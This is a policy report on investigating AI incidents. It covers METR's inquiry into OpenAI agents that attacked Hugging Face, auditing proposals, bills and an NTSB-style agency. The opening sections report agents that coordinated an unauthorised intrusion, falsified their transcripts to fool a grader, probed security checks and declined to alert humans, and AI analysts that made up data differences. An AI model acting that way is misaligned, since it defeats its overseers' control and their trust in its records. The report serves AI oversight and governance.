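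OpenAI had reviewed several drafts by the time it published its own report, so it could have taken this into account. It kept the older explanation, which is a good argument for letting outsiders write their own reports. If METR had only advised OpenAI, as CrowdStrike did, readers might never have learned of the disagreement.

The team also showed that the attack was organised. One agent, which had taken over a predecessor's notes, sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help others, and some pressed reluctant agents to go through with them. An agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments.

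A developer trying to prevent a repeat of the incident would not see agents making sacrifices for a group if it tested one agent at a time. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, most of them quickly.

The agents generally understood that they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. Many wrote in their reasoning that nobody had authorised them to touch Hugging Face's systems, and then carried on. But one agent decided that the whole thing was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The team searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

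At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and wherever the team found a stated reason, it was to fool the automated grader. Agents also often thought about getting past automated security checks at both companies. The team found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, which is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified transcript would mislead a human reader whether or not the agent meant it to.

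At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 ranked in the analysis as the attack's most important coordinators. The team suspected that some outside process had shut them down but did not know what it was. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. It would be useful to know whether a safeguard worked, somebody intervened or the companies were lucky, but safeguards were outside the team's remit.

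The findings soon reached Congress. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president stressed to a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Without the invitation to investigate, senators would have had to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for most of those facts.

### Credulous analysts and altered records

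The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but METR concedes that they had to rely substantially on the agents' analysis.

The AI analysts were not very good. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and the team took some time to notice. Another made up differences between two sets of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the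 case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The team noticed no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have caught one. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided this conflict, though perhaps with lower-quality analysis. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends heavily on the analyst's judgment, because a credulous analyst would tend to miss deception. The count of messages depends on that judgment much less, and the team could confirm who wrote a message by finding it in a transcript.

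The transcripts were another worry. The team counted at least 96 with falsified entries and expects the true number to be higher, since its search missed at least one case it already knew about. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity for ordinary technical reasons. The team reasonably inferred, but could not prove, that it would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had managed anything much more ambitious than small tests.

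The team's most serious limit was probably its lack of access to the main research model. It could read what the agents had written about their motives but could not rerun the model to check whether those statements were true. Anthropic's mistake in July of largely believing what its models said shows why such checks matter. METR's account of motive is partly protected from the same mistake because the agents' actions matched what they wrote. They spent days building tools to find out how the grader worked. Still, nobody has tested whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known there was no grader to fool.

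### An air crash with the manufacturer in charge

Most criticism of the investigation was about its scope. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). Fortune itself concluded that a regulator should be able to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

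In their report, the investigators called their work brief and their answers preliminary, listed the questions they had not been free to pursue, and devoted a long section to the weaknesses of their evidence. They also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and thought the data the company volunteered had greatly strengthened the report. This does not rebut Wildeford's complaint, which was about the limits OpenAI set, not how well the team worked within them. But no investigators with legal powers were going to investigate OpenAI, and if METR and Redwood had refused the terms, the public would have known less.

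A harder problem for invited investigators is that a good report on a narrow question can make the whole incident look better examined than it is. OpenAI can truthfully say that independent researchers investigated the incident. A reader who does not check the scope may assume they also looked into why staff let the evaluation continue in June, or whether the new safeguards work. The best protection is for investigators to publish the questions the developer refused, as METR did by comparing the agreement with its own earlier list. Few readers will get far enough into a long technical document to see the refused questions, so it would help to put them on the first page beside the dates.

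The scope also influenced what people talked about afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicised the findings by describing the agents on the message board as several AI "civilizations". According to Fortune, critics complained that this treated the agents too much like people and distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. Patel chose the word, but the investigation covered only the agents' conduct, so it was likely to produce vivid stories about them and could not produce equally vivid ones about managers.

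### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

If good experiences lead to more invitations, we would expect other developers to follow OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate incidents involving its agents. This is only weak evidence for METR's theory, because Anthropic had probably decided to cooperate before it could see how OpenAI's report would be received. It was already assembling transcripts for METR in August.

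The Anthropic inquiry could fill some of the gaps left at OpenAI. METR could test Anthropic's own analysis of the four break-ins, including the revised and more damaging diagnosis. An outsider might find that diagnosis still too generous, or find that the company has overcorrected.

METR does not appear to have published anything from this inquiry by early December 2026. It has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with the inquiry. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one section of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its models. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on that report, without the wider access Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)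 drew on much more internal evidence, but its subject was how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

The hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute also received outside attention, though not from METR. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The institute had run the test and detected the behaviour itself, so it did not need an invitation to find out what had happened.

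METR's inquiry does depend on one. At OpenAI, the team published four weeks after agreeing terms. By early December, the Anthropic inquiry had been going for about twelve weeks. That may mean METR is being more thorough, or that the two sides are still discussing a draft. Outsiders can't tell which until something is published.

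## The case for standing auditors with agreed access

OpenAI and METR settled what METR could investigate only after the attack on Hugging Face, which left METR in a weak position to negotiate. OpenAI already knew a good deal about what had gone wrong, and METR could see none of it without OpenAI's consent. A standing auditor would have agreed on its rights months earlier, before either side knew which questions would be embarrassing. A developer that wanted to narrow those rights after an incident would have to break its contract.

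A standing auditor would also know better where to look. METR's team learned only on its later visits how much its first transcripts left out. An auditor already working inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem before July, and an outsider with direct access to the board could have passed on May's internal warning.

Private auditors can also start sooner than a new government agency, which needs a law, a budget and experts who will accept government pay. A private group can start with a contract and a grant. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes investigating AI incidents.

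Both advantages depend on the contract's length and scope. If it expires after four months, or covers only routine testing, the auditor may have to negotiate access from scratch when something goes wrong.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a detailed plan for standing auditors six months before the Hugging Face attack. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His dozens of co-authors include three people from METR, though not every co-author endorses every claim. The plan covers developers of frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

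The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Standing auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of everything else. In OpenAI's incident, most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so an audit of ChatGPT could have been correct in every detail and still missed them. Brundage and colleagues also warn that parts which are safe separately may be dangerous together, and that a company may protect its public service well and its internal systems badly. The first warning fits the thousand agents sharing a message board. The second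 fits the agents' route out of OpenAI's test environment, which was a package server that no customer would see.

The auditors would study the developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and software. Hardware matters because records of how a company used its chips can reveal a training run it did not mention. Governance includes who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners.

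### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues expect some audits to go deeper than others. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", and an auditor would have to state the level of each conclusion.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors would get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The ability to query several versions of a model and read its chains of thought; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
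| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and to training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
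| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by mid-2026. With heavy investment, they thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

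METR's investigation of OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any level on this scale. The team's transcripts and interviews were closer to level 2, but METR could not run the main research model, and even a level 1 auditor could run the system under audit.

At the first two levels, auditors have to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That seems reasonable for a routine check, but less so after an incident, when a developer has the most to hide. The levels designed to catch deception were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

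Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They also point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. If developers and auditors agreed on a scale of access levels, a regulator could specify which level it requires.

### Independent auditors and secret evidence

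Under this plan, the developer would usually still choose and pay its auditor, at least at first. Brundage and colleagues are uneasy about this because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at level 3 someone other than the developer would have to pay.

Until then, the proposal relies on rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors' pay could not depend on their findings. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and audit firms would have to keep auditing separate from consulting. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

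Some of these rules are hard to apply to AI. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily exceed that limit. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work under a lead auditor who owns none, if they disclose their holdings. This is practical, but some of the hardest technical judgments in an audit might then come from people with a stake in the result.

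They also want a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee accounting firms. An equivalent for AI could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be a private non-profit with government backing, so that it could pay staff more than the government does.

A company's secrets also make it harder for the public to rely on the conclusions, because it can't see the evidence. Under the plan, auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on computers that the company monitors, and sometimes only part of the team would see it. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary of what the auditors examined, the level of assurance and the conclusions. If the company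 wrote the summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair.

The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the record would show its objections and the auditors' answers. Arbitrators would settle disputes about redactions. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would know roughly how much the auditor had seen. OpenAI has not told them that about CrowdStrike.

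Under the plan, a serious incident would trigger a review outside the normal timetable. The review would examine whether the safeguards had been in place and whether people had made sensible decisions, both questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's scope. Level 3 auditors could also pursue any relevant evidence, but a level 2 auditor would still have to negotiate for some of it.

### What the evaluators asked for

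The idea of standing auditors quickly gained support in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

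Evaluators responded within a week with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research groups that includes METR and AVERI. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access to data, tools and offices as a developer's own senior risk assessors. The main exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak to staff alone.

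The letter also asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board. Evaluators would have full editorial control over their reports. Developers could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This is stricter than the standard METR accepted in August, which let OpenAI remove anything not already public. But the exception for intellectual property could cover much of what an investigator needs to explain how training produced a behaviour.

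To protect evaluators from retaliation, the letter asks for safeguards against vindictive lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also asks each developer to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which would leave the developer with less to gain from picking a friendly one. Developers are asked to let these organisations say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

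More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Several others run organisations that evaluate AI, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, and could expect to get some of the work.

That interest does not make the conditions wrong, and some of them restrict evaluators as much as developers. For instance, the letter excludes evaluators that a developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with a developer. But the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who have moved between them and the industry.

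His sharper criticism concerns AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the letter presents as an example. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister still works at the company he is evaluating. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job there, and he worries that he will lose the job and any future invitation if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check would miss the pending offer and that the standard cannot deal with the hope of future access at all.

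The letter has the same weakness on the selection of evaluators. It asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but a developer unhappy with a report can let the contract expire and choose someone else next year. The evaluator could not easily prove that this was retaliation.

The letter says evaluators should assess "any significant incidents of real-world harm" as well as a developer's training, safeguards and oversight. That wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents' first messages in May or their takeover of the package server in June. Those events were still near misses at that stage, and they were the last good chances to prevent the attack.

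### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce such an arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it said it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Its reasoning is close to that of Brundage and colleagues. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

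Anthropic gave the six-member team company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

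This meets several of the Forum's conditions, at least on paper. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, works for Anthropic under a paid contract. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which had just reconstructed an attack by AI agents on its own servers and so would bring experience that few evaluators have. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

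Anthropic still chose all of these evaluators. It set criteria for its choice, including that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But a developer that writes the criteria can also change them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published in September, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to fund them.

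The first large test of METR's access was its assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

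METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

For that assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a right as broad as OpenAI's in August. METR had started the work two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may appear on better terms. But the case shows that a developer can keep most of an evaluator's evidence from the public without a veto. The public can read METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it can't check much of the reasoning.

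It is less clear what the October arrangement would add after an incident, beyond the six evaluators knowing whom to ask. The announcement is about risk assessments, which examine the dangers of a company's models and practices in general. Anthropic wrote in September that embedded evaluators could also report incidents, but METR's inquiry into Anthropic's four break-ins relies on a separate agreement that the company made afterwards.

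### OpenAI's more limited version

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge, it signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

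OpenAI's own description supports him. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment's needs. Assessors are thus given a set of permitted material, whereas an employee in a similar job could presumably look around and follow up anything odd. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to the original promise.

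Apollo has the most clearly defined job. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, that tough testing does not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposed building assessments around a developer's claims. This makes it easy to see whether the assessors reached an answer, but problems outside the chosen claims may get no attention. Apollo also warned that embedding assessors "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources, or if developers ignored the findings.

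The publication terms are in some ways better than METR's were in August. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not answer.

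One term would seriously hinder an incident investigation. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that. But conversations are often the only evidence of why people made a decision. If the on-call staff told an investigator why they had let the evaluation continue in June, OpenAI would have to attest to the answer before the investigator could publish it, unless someone had written it down.

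In August, OpenAI did not let METR investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour. In its new assignment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, examine the model at several stages and experiment on it. However, OpenAI chose the run, and METR's access in this first phase is limited to it. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring.

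Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is a stranger choice for an independent assessor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Under the Forum's letter, evaluators with significant other business with the developer would be excluded, and Goodfire might be one of them.

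The agreements were less than three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to judge their results. Some former OpenAI safety researchers have already called the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. The initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may well uncover near misses, since METR will search for failures that OpenAI's monitors did not detect, but neither METR nor Apollo has been assigned to investigate an incident.

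### Licensed verifiers

A law could make such arrangements harder to abandon. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, so its sponsors had been working on it before the Hugging Face attack became public.

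The bill would require large developers to publish a plan for managing the most serious risks and undergo an independent audit every year to check whether they were following it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Very large developers would also face continuing assessment by "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the federal government would license and oversee.

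These verifiers would have a harder job than the annual auditors. Daniel King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that they would assess whether a developer's plan, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. They could therefore find a plan inadequate even if an annual audit had found that the company followed it faithfully.

The bill does not specify which tests verifiers must use. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. Revocation matters because verifiers might compete to be lenient if developers hire them.

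The bill's forerunner, a June draft of the wider package, would have required large developers to hire the verifiers themselves, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fathom's enthusiasm for a competitive market suggests that the July bill works similarly. Licensing would improve on the present position by limiting developers to approved firms, but verifiers would still depend on their clients for income.

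The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Developers could redact the safety reports they publish about new models, on grounds ranging from trade secrets to national security.

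The internal-use rule is well suited to a case like OpenAI's, in which the main model was never on sale. But the developer would write the incident report, and the verifier would mainly judge whether the developer's plan was adequate. That is a different task from finding out why the plan failed on a particular day in July.

The June draft gave verifiers a more direct role in incidents. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, audits would have aimed to identify critical safety incidents, and developers would have had to report any potential hazard a verifier discovered. Some in the industry objected to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime".

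LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in House committees in early September. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Illinois has moved faster. On 6 July its governor signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Here too the developer picks the auditor. METR could start quickly at OpenAI only because the company wanted it there, and the long delay in Illinois weakens the claim that private auditors are quick to set up, at least where the law requires them.

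### Routine checks and sudden incidents

To prepare for incidents, an agreement needs to specify what triggers an investigation as well as provide good routine access. Harm to outsiders is too late a trigger. At OpenAI, an agreement that also counted near misses as triggers could have brought in an auditor in late May.

The auditor also needs some say over what happens to the evidence. OpenAI had good reasons to act quickly when it rebuilt the package server and locked away the main research model, but both steps left investigators with less evidence. An embedded evaluator could have asked for a copy of the server first, or for a secure way to test the model later, but only if the agreement required OpenAI to wait for an answer.

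Standing auditors also have a conflict of interest that newcomers don't. If safeguards that an auditor had approved later failed, it would be investigating its own judgment as well as the company's. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year and is now investigating Anthropic's break-ins. Nothing suggests that this has affected its work, but the overlap will become more common as the same few organisations take on more of these roles. Having several evaluators at each developer, as the Forum calls for, would help because one could investigate what another had approved.

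Of these arrangements, only the proposed federal licences would give an auditor authority beyond what a developer had agreed to or a state had told it to commission. The more limited authority is enough when the developer cooperates. If the developer decides after a bad incident that being sued for breach of contract would do it less damage than handing over the transcripts, the auditor can publish the refusal, resign or go to court, but none of these would produce the evidence quickly.

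## The case for a public investigating body

An air crash investigator can take the flight recorder without the airline's permission. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in The Guardian that Congress should give a federal agency similar powers over AI developers. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length.

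### An agency that chooses its own questions

Legal power is attractive mainly because it lets investigators set their own scope. METR had to accept OpenAI's dates and leave the company's safeguards out of its investigation, because OpenAI could refuse. An agency that can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, doesn't have to bargain this way.

The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, any other incident in July in which OpenAI's models entered a system without permission, and any events relating "in any way" to those incidents. Under that wording, Alabama could ask about three subjects that METR's agreement excluded: the agents' first messages in May, the June decision to let the evaluation continue, and the training that made cheating more common. OpenAI can object to a subpoena in court, but it can't exclude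 a subject on its own. But a state attorney general enforces consumer and criminal law, and probably has few staff who could interpret 1,300 agent transcripts.

Members of Congress who merely ask for information have had less success. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office called OpenAI's reply to his first questions insufficient because the company had not released the logs he wanted. OpenAI had referred him to its blog post, its talk at a security conference, and the work of METR and Redwood, so its answer relied on an investigation whose limits it had set itself.

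On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI further questions, including when the company learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, why it had not disclosed this, and when it told its board's safety committee about the breaches. No invited investigator had been free to pursue these questions. A single member of Congress needs a committee to issue a subpoena.

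Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has called for mandatory incident reporting, a more modest step. A public investigating agency would need a rule like this to learn about incidents, but the rule alone would leave the developer to investigate itself and write the account.

Arnold and Llerena would let the agency open an investigation only when an incident met clear triggers, and would confine the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a developer did not face several overlapping inquiries. The agency could also bring in outside experts such as METR, whose work would then be backed by the government's powers.

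### How the transportation board works

Arnold and Llerena's model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in 1974 because a regulator may have helped to cause an accident. If the Federal Aviation Administration approves a faulty part and the part fails, somebody else should examine the approval.

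The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve fixed five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board's investigators can enter an accident site, inspect and test wreckage, copy records and subpoena witnesses. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident and after certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight.

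The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which regulators and companies may reject. The Secretary of Transportation has to respond to recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. The board can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a rule. This is useful because people may speak more freely to an investigator who can't punish them.

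Federal law also bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence. Lawyers can use the factual records that its staff compile, but not the board's conclusions about the cause. A company can therefore help the board reach a damaging conclusion without that conclusion becoming evidence against it in a suit for damages. The protection is partial, since the facts alone may be enough to hurt the company's defense.

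The board's members usually discuss major reports and vote on them at a public meeting. The board publishes its final report along with much of the evidence, including technical studies and records of interviews. Readers can compare the conclusions with that evidence, which they can't do with CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and can't employ an expert on every engine and signalling system, so it invites manufacturers, operators and unions to join its investigations as "parties". Each party supplies technical specialists, who work under the board's investigators and help gather facts. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. Parties may propose findings at the end, but they have no role in the board's analysis or its decision on the cause.

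One criticism of this arrangement is that the people who understand a machine best often work for the company that may be at fault, and they learn of the evidence long before victims' families do. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned in a 2000 review that parties facing expensive lawsuits had conflicts of interest that could threaten the integrity of an investigation. The board has kept the system anyway because it would struggle to investigate without the parties' help.

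Under the party system, OpenAI's engineers would still have been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could have explained the package server and collected the transcripts, as they did for METR. Hugging Face could have been a party too, so the two companies would have shared evidence from the beginning. But the agency would have decided which transcripts it needed, and OpenAI, which declined METR's request for broader data, could not have declined the agency's.

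### Tesla breaks the publication rules

Parties also agree that only the board will release information about an investigation while it is under way. Tesla broke this rule in 2018.

On 23 March that year a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla became a party to the investigation. A week after the crash it announced that its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had been on. It said the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before the impact, and that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the drive. The board said it was unhappy that Tesla had released this information. On 11 April Tesla publicly blamed Huang for not paying attention, and the next day the board removed the company as a party.

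Tesla claimed it had withdrawn first. It accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety and complained that the rules would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot for more than a year.

Tesla's statements were accurate but left out the company's own share of the cause. In its preliminary report in June, the board added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. The car had also sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour in the final three seconds. In February 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied on Autopilot too much. The board also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention poorly.

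After the removal, Tesla's specialists could no longer take part in the investigation, but the board still had its subpoena power and finished its work. An invited investigator, by contrast, depends on the company for access. If OpenAI had fallen out with METR in August, METR would have lost that access and OpenAI would have lost very little.

In July 2026, the publication rule would probably have kept OpenAI from announcing a motive that METR later found to be incomplete. But it might also have delayed OpenAI's admission and technical report, which were useful to others. Anthropic, for example, began searching its own records two days after the admission. An AI agency would need to let developers warn others about a danger immediately, while reserving explanations of the cause for the investigators. This line may be hard to draw, since a useful warning often includes a guess about the cause.

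Legal power to obtain evidence doesn't help when the evidence no longer exists. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the NTSB wanted to know who had removed and refitted it at the factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and it had recorded over the security footage. OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board in early July, before anyone outside the company had suffered harm. A duty to preserve evidence could have saved the message board only if it covered near misses.

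### What governments can demand now

No American agency has this combination of powers over AI incidents. Several laws and inquiries provide parts of it.

| Law or inquiry | Who investigates | What the government can compel | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | A report to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
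| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer, under the eye of a new office in the state's financial regulator | A report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Annual reports from the new office |
| EU AI Act | The developer at first; the European Commission's AI Office can make its own inquiries | Incident reports, documents, and access to a model in order to evaluate it | No guaranteed public account of an incident |
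| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | The FTC | Documents and testimony, with a court order if a company refuses | Usually little until the agency sues, settles or closes the case |

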